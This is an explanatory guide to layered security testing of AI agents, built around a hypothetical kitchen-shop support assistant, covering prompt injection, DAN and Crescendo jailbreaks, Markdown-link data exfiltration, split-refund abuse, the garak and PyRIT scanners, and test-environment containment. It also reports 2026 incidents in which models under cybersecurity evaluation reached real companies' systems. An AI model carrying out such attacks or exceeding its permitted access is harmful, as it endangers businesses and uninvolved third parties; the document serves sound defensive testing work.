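# Testing the model, the agent workflow and the application separately in AI security assessments

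## What the three layers are and why they are tested separately

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and returns text. In many current products, other software acts on the model's output. For example, it runs a database query or makes a payment specified in the output, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the job is done. Such a product is called an AI agent. A security assessment of an agent is an authorised attempt to make it cause harm before an attacker does, and to learn which part needs fixing.

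To find that part, assessors test each layer separately. They first test the language model through its own interface, then the workflow that turns the model into an agent, then the conventional application around both. Finally, they test everything together. The boundaries between layers are partly a matter of choice and differ between published guides, so it helps to define the terms using an invented product.

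### One ticket through a support assistant

A hypothetical online shop for kitchen goods runs a support assistant. Customers log in and file tickets through a web form. The assistant reads each ticket, searches a knowledge base, looks up orders, issues refunds and writes replies, which appear in the support staff's web console. The knowledge base holds help articles and answers that other customers have posted. Refunds of up to $50 go through automatically, and larger ones need staff approval.

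A customer files a ticket asking for a refund on order 1182, a $38 kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. The shop's software assembles a *context*, which is all the text and tool definitions that the model receives in one call. Here it contains a system prompt (standing instructions from the shop's developers, including the refund rules), the definitions of three tools, and the text of the ticket.

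The model's first output is a *tool call*, a structured request that other software carries out. This one requests the record of order 1182. The model has no connection to the order database, so ordinary code parses the request, runs the query and appends the record to the context. The second call to the model, with this longer context, produces a request to search the knowledge base for "damaged on arrival". The third produces a request to refund $38, and the payment service issues the refund. The fourth produces an apology and a confirmation in plain text, and the software then stops calling the model and displays the text in the console.

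That cycle of model call, tool call and result is the *agent loop*, and the ordered record of it is a *trace*. This trace has four model calls and three tool calls. The model carried nothing over from one call to the next, so the software sent the whole history each time. Anyone who can get text into that history can therefore influence every later step.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* means placing hostile instructions in the model's context. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct from indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker gives the instructions to the model as its user. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants them in something the model will later read, such as a website, a document, a local file or a tool definition.

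The support assistant is open to both direct and indirect attacks. A customer can attack it directly by writing in his ticket that a manager has already approved a $400 refund and that the assistant should issue it now. He can also attack it indirectly by posting an "answer" with the same kind of instruction in the knowledge base and waiting for an innocent customer's ticket to trigger a search that retrieves it.

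Whether a hostile ticket counts as a direct or indirect attack depends on how the workflow lays out the context. If the developers wrap each ticket in their own message, such as "process the following ticket", the customer's words reach the model as material to work on, much as a retrieved article does. A tester should therefore record the layout along with the attack.

Programmers largely solved a similar, older problem in databases. A database can tell commands from values when the two are sent separately, which stops an attacker from slipping a command into a search box. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a software vendor's explainer, contrasts this with LLMs, which receive the system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool outputs as one stream of tokens with no enforced boundary between them. Bazinska and colleagues describe such weaknesses as insecure features rather than bugs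 to be patched, because the ability to follow instructions in ordinary language is also what makes the model useful.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation for software security, put prompt injection at the top of its August 2026 list of risks for LLM applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, although recorded incidents are still relatively few. The ranking therefore reflects practitioners' fears at least as much as their experience.

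### A formal description of an agent

Bazinska and colleagues, who work at the security company Lakera, the UK AI Security Institute and two universities, give a definition of an agent that makes the layers easier to draw. It has one model and four processing components:

- $m: \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{O}$, the model, which maps a context to an output (text, a tool call, or both);
- $f_{\text{in}}: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{C}$, the input processor, which turns a request into the first context;
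- $f_{\text{proc}}: \mathcal{O} \times \mathcal{C} \times \mathbb{N} \to \mathcal{C}$, the processing function, which takes the latest output, the current context and a step counter, runs any tool calls and builds the next context;
- $f_{\text{stop}}: \mathcal{O} \times \mathbb{N} \to \{0,1\}$, the stopping condition;
- $f_{\text{out}}: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{R}$, the response processor, which formats the final answer.

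Given a request $I$, the agent starts from $C_1 = f_{\text{in}}(I)$ and computes $O_t = m(C_t)$. While $f_{\text{stop}}(O_t, t) = 0$, it sets

$$C_{t+1} = f_{\text{proc}}(O_t, C_t, t)$$

and calls the model again. When the stopping condition returns 1, at step $T$, the agent returns $R = f_{\text{out}}(O_T)$. For the cracked kettle, $I$ is the ticket, $O_1$ is the order lookup, $O_2$ the search, $O_3$ the refund request and $O_4$ the reply, so $T = 4$.

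The notation treats the model as stateless, meaning that $O_t$ depends only on $C_t$. Bazinska and colleagues call this a conceptual choice that loses no generality, since anyone can rewrite a model that caches its history as one that receives the full history on each call. A tester who has saved $C_3$ can therefore replay the moment before the refund, with or without hostile text in it, and need not run the rest of the agent.

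The same notation can define a weakness in the model. An attacker with partial control of the context inserts an attack $a$ into $C_t$, producing a poisoned context $C_t^p(a)$. The attack exploits the model if the output $m(C_t^p(a))$ differs from the normal output $O_t$. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because an LLM usually samples its output with some randomness, so two runs on the same harmless ticket can differ. Bazinska and colleagues deal with this in practice by scoring, from 0 to 1, how close an output comes to what the attacker wanted, and they built their b3 benchmark to compare models on such scores. The definition also doesn't require harm, so a request for a $400 refund counts as a changed output whether or not anybody pays it.

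### Where the lines fall

The *model level*, $m$, is the language model accessed through its own interface, with any filters its provider builds in but without the shop's tools or data.

Everything else in the formal description belongs to $f$. That is enough for Bazinska and colleagues, whose purpose is to compare models. An assessor has to split $f$ once more, because $f_{\text{proc}}$ as defined covers both the code that parses a refund request and the payment service that pays the refund, and in most companies different teams own the two.

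The *agent-workflow level* consists of the parts that turn the model into an agent: the system prompt, context assembly, retrieval, memory, the choice of tools, the loop, hand-offs between agents, and any guardrails inside the loop. A guardrail is a filter or classifier, separate from the main model, that blocks or flags inputs, outputs or tool calls. The *application level* is the conventional software around the agent: login, permissions, the back ends that carry out tool calls, data stores, output display, the sandbox, the network and the logs. In the support assistant, the code that passes "refund $38 on order 1182" to the payment service is part of the workflow level, while the payment service's check that order 1182 belongs to this customer is part of the application level.

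The placement of a few components could easily have gone another way.

The system prompt belongs to the workflow here because the shop's developers write it and can change it quickly, and the model's provider has never seen it. It could also be counted with the model, since only the model processes it.

Retrieval spans the workflow and application layers. The workflow determines what to search for and how to insert the results into the context. The index is a data store whose permissions can fail with no model involved. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a page of its AI Exchange, recommends querying the index directly with the credentials of different users. An index that returns documents a user is not allowed to see has failed, even if the model later doesn't use them.

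Whether a guardrail belongs to the model or the workflow depends on who runs it. Bazinska and colleagues note that a call to $m$ in practice includes the provider's own filters, which an outside tester generally cannot remove. A classifier that the shop adds to its loop is part of the workflow. If the shop switched to a model it hosted itself, it would lose the provider's filters, and any replacement would be part of the workflow, even though the attack had not changed.

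In multi-agent systems, the line between model and workflow also depends on which model is being tested. To apply their framework to several cooperating models, Bazinska and colleagues pick one as $m$ and include the outputs of the others in $f_{\text{proc}}$. A second model that drafts the refund summary can therefore be the model in one test and part of the workflow in the next.

The lines between the layers are a practical convention. Each lies where a tester can replace what is on one side, because a boundary without such an access point would be of little use in a test. At the model's interface, the tester can send contexts to the model without the rest of the product, or replace the model with a *stub model*, a script that emits whatever output the tester chooses. At the tool interface, the tester can send refund requests straight to the payment service.

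### Why test the layers separately

A model can respond differently to the same input, while an access check normally gives the same result each time. If a hostile ticket produces an improper refund request in 3 runs out of 100, a tester who tries it once will probably see nothing. An attacker who files 50 such tickets has about a 78% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.97^{50}$, if the runs are independent). In contrast, if the payment service's check on who owns an order refuses a request once, it will refuse the same request every time the data is the same. One well-chosen request can therefore expose a missing check, but testing the model takes many runs to estimate a failure rate.

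OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) lists stochastic evaluation among the main differences from traditional red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation's defences), and warns that a prompt that fails at first may succeed on a later attempt. OWASP's AI Exchange asks testers to report observed reproduction rates instead of a single pass or fail. Conventional software also has intermittent timing faults, but a programmer can usually find the cause in the code and remove it, which nobody can yet do for a behaviour that a language model shows 3% of the time.

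The agent workflow is ordinary code, like the application, but its input is the model's output. A fault in the agent loop may therefore appear only on the rare runs in which the model emits an unusual tool call. Testers can solve this by replacing the model with a stub that emits the unusual call every time.

The layers also need different tools. OWASP notes in the guide that common tools for evaluating LLMs are typically built for standalone models or web interfaces, and that many may not apply directly in other phases of an assessment. Some tests don't need a model. To check a content filter, for example, it can be quicker to write the offending text by hand than to get a model to produce it. One of the tools the guide recommends is the Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT), Microsoft's open-source framework for automated attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for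 Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) uses hands-on tests and a gap analysis to examine how far PyRIT can be used to test agents.

The evidence also differs by layer. For the model, it is a set of transcripts with a success rate and the rule used to score them. For the workflow, it is a trace showing what entered the context and which tool calls the model made. For the application, it is often one request and its response, plus the changed database row.

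The layers also need different people to test and fix them. OWASP says that teams need both machine-learning and offensive-security expertise. For products with retrieval it adds search engineering, because many failures there come from broken permissions or unfiltered document parsers, which a tester who only writes prompts won't catch. If the shop rents the support assistant's model, only the provider can retrain it. The shop's AI developers can rewrite the system prompt or add a check to the loop, and the payments team can enforce the $50 limit in the payment service. Retraining and a better prompt only make an attack on the model less likely to succeed, while a limit written in ordinary code, whether in the loop or in the payment service, still holds when such an attack fully succeeds. OWASP's general rule is that controls that exist only in a system prompt are not enforced against injection.

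OWASP (2026) drew a similar conclusion for design when it announced its new list of risks. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and must put enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do. This seems right for any model that processes text from strangers, so an assessor wants to know separately how often the model is fooled and what happens when it is.

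### Microsoft's lesson from over 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team has tested more than 100 generative AI products. It concluded that an attack that works on the bare model may not work in the finished product, and that a team that tests only the model will miss weaknesses in the other components.

OWASP's guide contains an example of each. The first uses images in Markdown, a simple formatting language. An attacker gets the model to write an image link whose address contains private data. When a browser tries to load the image, it sends that data to the attacker's server. The finding is real at the model level because the model does write the link. Whether any data leaks depends on the console, which may strip unknown addresses before it displays the text. OWASP uses this example to distinguish theoretical risk from actual operational risk.

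The second example is a set of exploits against Microsoft's Copilot that researchers presented at the Black Hat conference in 2024. According to OWASP, these mostly exploited weak search permissions in the surrounding system rather than the model itself. A plain request could therefore return sensitive data even if the model had passed every jailbreak test.

Microsoft's lesson comes from accumulated experience, not measurement, and it doesn't show how often a model-level result fails to carry over. As a warning against testing only one layer, it is about as well grounded as anything in this field. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites Microsoft's report in criticizing many current exercises for focusing too narrowly on the model.

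### How published schemes cut the system

An assessor who reads the published guides will find the same components under different headings. Four schemes are worth comparing.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* divides red teaming into four phases: model, implementation, system and runtime. OWASP calls the third phase "system evaluation" in the body of the guide but "infrastructure assessment" on the guide's web page.

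The *AI Testing Guide*, a separate project that OWASP still classes as an incubator, reached version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. The project's repository lists 32 tests in four categories: application (14), model (7), infrastructure (6) and data (5). Practical DevSecOps' *OWASP AI Testing Guide Explained* links these categories to Google's Secure AI Framework.

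For penetration tests of agents, the AI Exchange page lists another four layers: LLM reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and inter-agent communication. Majumdar and colleagues use a micro level for the model and a macro level for the whole system across seven stages of its life, from inception to retirement. They place a "meta" level above both for risks that arise from interactions.

| Scheme | Model level | Agent-workflow level | Application level | Outside all three |
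|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | Most of "model": jailbreaks, extraction, robustness | Most of "implementation": prompt guardrails, retrieval, tools; from "runtime": agent memory and multi-agent faults | Most of "system": code execution, sandbox, resource limits; access control from "implementation" | Training pipeline; staff over-reliance and business processes |
| OWASP, *AI Testing Guide* | Most of "model": evasion, inversion, goal alignment; from "application": direct prompt injection | No category of its own; indirect injection and agentic limits are in "application", plugin boundaries in "infrastructure" | Parts of "infrastructure" and "data": resource exhaustion, runtime exfiltration | Poisoned training sets, dataset diversity, consent |
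| OWASP, AI Exchange | "LLM reasoning", in part | The rest of "LLM reasoning"; "inter-agent communication"; the loop's side of "tool execution" | "Infrastructure"; the back end's side of "tool execution" | Little |
| Majumdar and colleagues | "Micro" | No level of its own; interactions come under "meta" | The technical side of "macro" | Inception, retirement, organisational matters |

The sharpest disagreement is over prompt injection, the risk everyone ranks first. The *AI Testing Guide* classifies it as an application test, while the AI Exchange places it under LLM reasoning. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* puts it under model evaluation and lists closely related jailbreak tests again under implementation. A customer who orders "application testing" could therefore receive thorough prompt injection testing from one supplier and none from another, and both suppliers could cite OWASP's guidance.

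Guides disagree nearly as much about where tools belong. One puts plugin tests under implementation, another puts them under infrastructure, and the AI Exchange gives tool execution its own layer. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* includes access control in three of its four phases. There is some reason for the repetition, because permissions can fail at the login, at the tool back end or between two agents, but it makes it hard to tell who has covered what.

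The schemes differ partly because they have different purposes. Majumdar and colleagues follow a system through its life, so their macro level begins with whether the problem needs AI at all. The AI Exchange page follows the surfaces that a penetration tester attacks, and for retrieval it uses five further layers, from document ingestion to the generated output. OWASP's newest document, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, is organised by phases instead of layers. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists the manual with an eight-phase method, and NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it, describes the phases as steps of an engagement, from planning through exploitation to remediation. A team can use those steps on any layer.

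For the support assistant, it is safest to name specific components in the scope, such as "the refund service, called directly with two customers' credentials", because "the application layer" means different things to different people.

### The objection that only the whole system can be secure

A serious argument against dividing the product into layers is that security is a property of the whole system in use. Customers lose money because of what the whole assistant does, and they never deal with the model $m$ alone. Majumdar and colleagues use systems theory to argue that an agent acts in its own loop, nested in further loops with people, other agents and its environment, and that some weaknesses exist only in these interactions. On this view, a report that passes each layer separately could be accurate in every statement and still mislead its reader about the security of the product.

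The support assistant can fail in this way. Suppose the payment service accepts any refund of up to $50 on an order that belongs to the customer. The system prompt forbids the model from requesting refunds above $50 without approval, and the model complies in tests. The loop allows twelve steps per ticket. A customer with a $400 order then asks for a refund in eight instalments of $50. Each request is within the limit and every component works as designed, so the customer receives the full $400 without any staff involvement.

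So the objection is right about what a set of separate passes is worth, but it does not show that separate tests are pointless. Majumdar and colleagues do not claim this either. They want system-level examination in addition to component testing, and they describe their micro and macro levels as complementary. A joint test establishes harm by showing that an attacker with realistic access can get money out, while testers use separate tests to find the causes.

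In the cruder attack, a ticket claims that a manager approved a $400 refund. If a joint test ends with the refund paid, the tester knows that the assistant is unsafe but not why. Replaying the ticket against the model shows how often it requests the refund. A stub model that always requests it shows whether the loop checks the amount. A direct call to the payment service shows whether the service requires proof of approval. Each result goes to a different team. A joint test that ends with no refund is even less informative, since the model may have declined by chance on that run while the payment service would have paid without proof of approval.

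For the eight instalments, the order of testing is reversed. Every layer met its own specification, so no test of a single layer would have found the loss. A joint run finds it, and a direct call to the payment service then confirms the fault to fix, which is that the service keeps no running total for each order.

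## Planning the assessment and choosing what to test at each layer

The eight $50 refunds broke no rule the shop had written for any single component, so a tester who plans from a list of components could easily miss them. The tester is much more likely to think of them by first asking how the shop could pay out money it doesn't owe. It therefore makes sense to plan from harmful outcomes and then decide which layers to test.

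### From harms back to inputs

The planning steps, in order, are these:

1. Write down the outcomes that the shop cannot accept. For the support assistant, these include paying a refund that nobody is owed, showing one customer another's orders, sending a customer to a fraudster's website, and running a hostile script in a staff member's browser. The shop's managers should help write this list, since they know what each loss would cost.
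2. List every input that an outsider can influence. OWASP names user input, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages between agents. Tickets and posted answers are obvious. The order record is easier to miss, but suppose it includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout. Each order lookup then puts a stranger's words into the context.
3. Mark the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to software that acts on them. The assistant has one where tickets enter the loop, one where search results enter the context, one where code parses the model's output, one at the payment service and one at the staff console.
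4. Work back from each harm to the inputs that could cause it.
5. Assign each path to the layers it crosses, and choose a test for each crossing.
6. Check that the controls work in ordinary use before attacking them. OWASP's reason is that a tester who skips this can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. An honest request for a $60 refund should go to staff for approval. If it doesn't, nobody needs a clever prompt to get past the $50 limit.

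The improper refund shows how the fourth and fifth steps work. Money leaves the shop only if the payment service accepts a request, which can come from the agent loop or from anyone else who can reach the service on the shop's internal network. The loop sends a request when the model's output contains one. The model may produce one because of hostile text in a ticket, a posted answer or a delivery note, or because it misreads the refund rules with no attacker involved. Four of these five paths cross all three layers. The path through the internal network involves only the application, so testing with prompts would not find it.

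A plan that starts from harms can miss those nobody thought of, so published risk lists are a useful check, although they also have limits. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest ranking gave practitioners' votes 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents 25%. The project leads also restrict that list to models that serve as a component inside an application, and refer readers to a separate list for agents once a model has tools and memory. The support assistant can pay refunds, so its tester should check the plan against both lists.

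### The eight phases of OWASP's manual

Planning is the first of eight phases in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, dated October 20, 2026 on OWASP's website. The details below follow NeuralTrust's July description of a draft then open for public comment, and the final wording may differ.

1. Planning: the team sets objectives, skills and rules of engagement.
2. Reconnaissance: testers gather information about the target, for example by inferring the model family from the way it refuses requests. If the shop names its model, this takes a minute.
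3. Attack surface mapping: testers chart entry points, data flows, trust boundaries and guardrails, then compare the chart with known threats.
4. Exploitation: testers carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence: testers check whether a compromise outlasts one session. In the support assistant, a hostile answer in the knowledge base would.
6. Impact assessment: testers measure what data was exposed and how far the damage could spread.
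7. Reporting: testers score the results in a way that others can reproduce.
8. Remediation: the team turns successful attacks into regression tests and monitoring rules.

Planning from harms starts with guesses about impact, and the impact phase, sixth here, establishes which of those harms happened. A tester could go through all eight phases using only the chat window, but whether that is enough depends on what access the tester has.

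### What each kind of access hides

| Access | What the tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Product interface only | What an outside customer can achieve | Which layer stopped a failed attack; whether a refund announced in a reply really happened |
| Model endpoint | How often the model follows hostile text, over many cheap runs | Everything the shop built around the model |
| Traces | What entered the context and which tool calls the model requested | What a back end did beyond the result it returned; requests that bypass the loop |
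| Source code | Missing checks, and branches that seldom run | How often the model triggers them; settings that differ in the live system |
| Test accounts in two tenants | Whether one customer can reach another's data | Faults that need a different role, such as a staff account |
| Swapping the model or switching off guardrails | Which control stopped an attack | How likely the attack is to work in the product as customers use it |

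A tester who has access only to the product interface and gets a polite refusal for a $400 ticket can't tell whether the model, a guardrail or the payment service stopped it. Traces would usually show which one did within a few minutes.

A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data the software must keep apart from everyone else's. In the kitchen shop, each customer account is a tenant. The tester needs two accounts so that he can place an invented order in one and try to read it from the other, knowing what a leak would look like. With only one account, he could look for leaks only by trying to read a real customer's orders, which he shouldn't do.

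The drawback of switching off a guardrail is that the tester is then attacking a product that no customer uses. OWASP advises sending attacks through the system's own interface so that the test includes the production filters. A tester with enough time should test both with and without the guardrail. If attacks often succeed without it and never with it, the shop depends entirely on one classifier, and reworded attacks that get past that classifier would often succeed.

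An assessor may have 20 days, while real attackers can take months, and access to source code and traces makes up some of the difference. Some buyers object that this much access is unrealistic because real attackers get only the web form. However, the tester can use it to find a weakness and then try to reproduce that weakness with a customer's access, which shows whether an outsider could reach it. OWASP similarly wants testers to introduce poisoned documents by a route that an attacker would realistically have.

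Buyers can also learn something about a supplier's method from the access it requests. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor, which include a warning about those who examine only the model's output and never test tool calls or workflow actions. A supplier who offers to assess an agent but asks only for the address of the chat window can do little more than examine that output.

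### How the plan changes with who runs the model

If a provider hosts the model, the tester can send it contexts but can't inspect its weights (the numbers set during training) or remove the provider's filters. The provider may also update the model during the assessment, so the shop should keep the model on one version where it can, and the tester should record the version with every result. The provider's terms may restrict attack traffic, so the shop should agree with the provider in writing on what is allowed before testing starts.

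Self-hosting the model removes some of these limits but adds components to test. The tester can fix the sampling settings, run as many attempts as the hardware allows, and use attacks that need the weights. The servers that run the model and the store that holds its weights become part of the shop's application, so they need conventional security tests. OWASP's scenarios for agents include an attacker who substitutes a different variant of the model, so the tester should also confirm that the running version is the one the shop approved.

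Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. Suppose the shop used 30,000 old tickets. Those tickets may contain addresses and phone numbers that the model can now reproduce. Customers wrote the tickets, so a hostile customer could have planted examples in the training data. The extra training may also have weakened the model's resistance to hostile instructions. The simplest check is to run the same attacks on the original and fine-tuned models and compare the results.

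Developers often publish security tests of their own models. These can replace much of the shop's model-level work if they cover the version and filters the shop uses and the same kind of attack, and if they state the number of tries and the scoring rule. A shop can easily misjudge the match. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs its cybersecurity capability evaluations without the safeguards that accompany its generally available models, to measure what the underlying model can do. The scores therefore describe a different configuration from the one a customer rents. They also measure the model's skill at breaking into computers, which is little evidence of how easily a hostile ticket can steer the model.

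Even a closely matching test by the developer can't replace testing the workflow or the application, because the developer has never seen the shop's refund tool. If the shop has fine-tuned the model, the published results describe only the model before fine-tuning.

### Fixing coverage in advance

OWASP asks testers to set minimum coverage criteria before they begin, specifying which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. For retrieval, the criteria also specify which document sources, configurations and permission boundaries to test. Without such criteria, a team that finds a promising jailbreak early can spend the rest of the assessment on variations of it, then define the scope to match what it tested.

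For the support assistant, reasonable criteria would be:

- The same 60 attack texts go in through tickets, posted answers and delivery notes, with enough repetitions to estimate a rate.
- Tickets include single messages and longer exchanges. OWASP warns that resistance to a single message doesn't predict what happens over a long conversation.
- Every tool receives direct calls from two customer accounts.
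- Planted answers include some that rank low in the search results, since a later ranking step can still bring them into the context.

These criteria measure coverage of the list of inputs and boundaries, but that list may be incomplete. A team could meet every criterion and never learn that a courier company's status messages also enter the context.

When the team misses a criterion, it should report the gap, because a reader may otherwise assume that the untested path is safe. OWASP is right about this danger, but it calls coverage gaps findings, which blurs the difference between a weakness the team has shown and a path it hasn't tested. A separate list of gaps is clearer, provided that it is as prominent as the findings.

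### A plan for 20 tester-days

The plan below assumes that a provider hosts the model and that the shop hasn't fine-tuned it and grants all the access described above. It doesn't include time for writing the report or retesting.

| Harm | Path | Layers | Tests | Access needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | Ticket or delivery note → model → loop → payment service; or directly to the payment service | All three | Direct refund requests; a stub model that requests $400, then $50 eight times; hostile tickets in the whole product | Test payment service, two accounts, model swap, traces | 5 |
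| A customer reads another customer's data | Ticket → order lookup or search → reply | Workflow, application | Direct lookups and searches from one account for records planted in the other; then the same by ticket | Two accounts, direct access to tools and search index | 4 |
| A posted answer misleads an innocent customer or triggers a tool call | Knowledge base → search → context → reply or tool call | All three | Post the answer through the public form; check which questions retrieve it; then measure what the model does with it | Customer account, copy of the knowledge base, traces | 4 |
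| A hostile script runs in the staff console | Ticket → reply → console | Mostly application | Hand-written replies sent to the console | Staff test account | 1 |
| Any of these, through the model's own weakness | Hostile text in the context → model | Model | Replay of saved contexts with hostile text added | Endpoint with the same model version | 2 |
| Harms that nobody listed | Unknown | All three | Unscripted attacks on the whole product | All of the above | 2 |
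| Damage done by the test itself | Test environment → outside world | Application | Checks for outbound connections; ordinary requests as a baseline | Network and account administration | 2 |

Refunds get the most time because they lose money directly and the refund path has the most places to fail. Data leaks get four days. Each direct lookup is quick and gives a definite answer, but order lookup and search need separate permission tests. The knowledge base also gets four days because one hostile post can affect many customers without further action by its author, and the tester has to find out which realistic questions retrieve it. OWASP recommends confirming that search retrieves a planted document before testing whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise the tester may credit the model with resisting text it never received.

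The console needs only a day because there is one display to test, and a tester can write the hostile replies by hand. The model gets only two days, even though it is the part most people worry about, because the shop can't retrain a rented model and the rest of the plan is already based on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. Two days should be enough to estimate how often that happens with the shop's own contexts.

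By layer, this comes to two days on the model, four on the workflow, six on the application and six on joint tests, with two for preparation. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) uses a similar order in its red teaming guide, where testers develop attack scenarios, try individual prompts, and then attack the entire LLM system. The exact split is a matter of judgement. A fine-tuned model would justify about five days of model testing instead of two, and the shop would do better to pay for the three extra days than to take them from the refund tests.

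### Why the test environment needs containment

An assessor tries to make an agent misbehave while it has working tools. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the misbehaviour can affect people who never agreed to take part. A careless test of the support assistant could result in real refunds, emails to real customers, or a malicious answer stored where the live product will retrieve it.

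Several AI developers disclosed failures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The runs used an environment from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had accessed protected systems at three companies during a test in May, also run by Irregular. OpenAI and Meta reported that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests too. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each blamed some form of misconfiguration in the test environment.

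The boundary between the test network and the internet failed because, in effect, it was assumed and no software enforced it. Anthropic believed the environment was closed and told the model so in its prompt, but a connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. According to Xinhua, Irregular said human error had also let a fictional company's name overlap with a real internet domain. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

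Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the runs and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. The two affected organisations it had contacted by then had noticed nothing, so an assessor can't rely on victims to report a problem. The Record reports that Irregular's postmortem did not give the number of incidents, so their full extent is unclear.

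Other incidents that summer had different causes. Anthropic points out that OpenAI's models reached the software platform Hugging Face by exploiting an unknown vulnerability in an isolated environment. A check for open connections would not have caught that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes the company's own cases from a UK AI Security Institute test in which the testers deliberately gave the model internet access.

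The support assistant has three narrow tools and can't run arbitrary commands, so a test of it is much less dangerous. The same mistakes are still possible, and the precautions are cheap:

- Block all outbound traffic except the route to the model's provider. Then try to reach an outside address from every machine in the test, including the tool back ends, and repeat the check after each configuration change.
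- Use invented customers, worthless credentials and domain names ending in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register. A made-up name that is free today may belong to someone next week.
- Watch the logs while tests run, and give a named person the authority to stop them.
- Agree in writing who checks the network, the shop or the supplier.

Containing a test can make it less realistic. OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and a simple imitation of the payment service would probably lack the fault that lets eight instalments through. The test copy should therefore run the real payment code with the real limits, with only the connection to the bank removed.

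## Testing the model on its own

The 20-day plan gives the model only two days, and software does most of the testing in that time. A tester needs hundreds of attempts to measure a failure that happens 3 times in 100, and typing them by hand would be tedious. The tester decides what the software should test and how far to trust the failure rates it measures.

### How a scanner works

garak is an open-source scanner that NVIDIA maintains. Its developers describe it in garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* as a set of interchangeable parts. A *generator* wraps the target, which may be a bare model or a whole dialogue system, and deals with logging in, sending prompts and collecting replies. A *probe* holds the attack prompts for one kind of weakness and sets how often to send them. A *detector* examines the replies for one kind of failure.

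A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to drop its rules. One old family of jailbreaks, "DAN" (for "do anything now"), tells the model to play a character who has no rules and to label that character's answers. To run the DAN prompts, garak loads their probe, which lists suitable detectors, and sends the prompts through the generator. The detector then searches every reply for the label. A reply that contains the label is a *hit*, meaning that the attack worked, and any other reply is a *pass*. An evaluator totals the hits and passes.

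Searching for a label is fast, but a model that gives the forbidden answer without the label will pass. Most of garak's detectors use keywords or a classifier. The log keeps every prompt and reply, so a tester can check a sample for answers the detector missed.

Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building tests. Its components are prompt datasets, converters, targets, attacks and scorers. A converter rewrites a prompt, for example by translating it, rephrasing it in 100 ways or drawing it onto an image. An attack strategy combines the other components and sends the result to a target. Some strategies send a single message, while others hold a conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps. A scorer rates the response, and the score determines whether the strategy continues.

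A PyRIT target can be something other than a model, such as a storage account where the attack leaves a document for a second target to read later. With the support assistant, the first target could be the public form for knowledge-base answers and the second could be the assistant itself, although this would no longer test the model on its own.

For the shop, garak suits a broad overnight sweep, and PyRIT suits a few attack objectives that matter to the shop, such as getting the model to request a $400 refund. The tools overlap, since garak also has adaptive probes, which change their prompts based on how the target responds.

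### The endpoint decides the layer

Both garak and PyRIT can test more than one layer. garak can connect to any web service if the tester supplies an address, a template with a gap for the prompt, and the name of the field that holds the reply. Microsoft lists model interfaces, custom web endpoints and browser-driven web applications among PyRIT's targets. In Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment*, the scan target is likewise either a bare model endpoint or a model combined with guardrails. The same set of prompts can therefore test only the model in one run and most of the product in another, and the two reports will look alike.

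An experiment in NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* shows how much a chatbot's configuration affects its scan results. NVIDIA ran garak against a sample chatbot in four configurations. The first was the bare model, the second added general instructions in the prompt, the third added rules for refusing unwanted topics, and the fourth added checks on inputs and outputs. The figures below are protection rates, so higher is better.

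| Attack type | Bare model | Plus instructions | Plus topic rules | Plus input and output checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing an offensive text | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Reproducing known malware signatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |

The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is long obsolete, so these numbers aren't useful for choosing a model. But they show how much results can depend on the endpoint tested. Protection against malware signatures was 4% at one endpoint and 97% at another, and a tester could have correctly reported either figure. Adding protection didn't always improve the scores. The instructions made the chatbot worse at resisting offensive continuations, and the score against DAN prompts was lower when the final checks were added. NVIDIA didn't examine whether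 the added rules also blocked legitimate requests.

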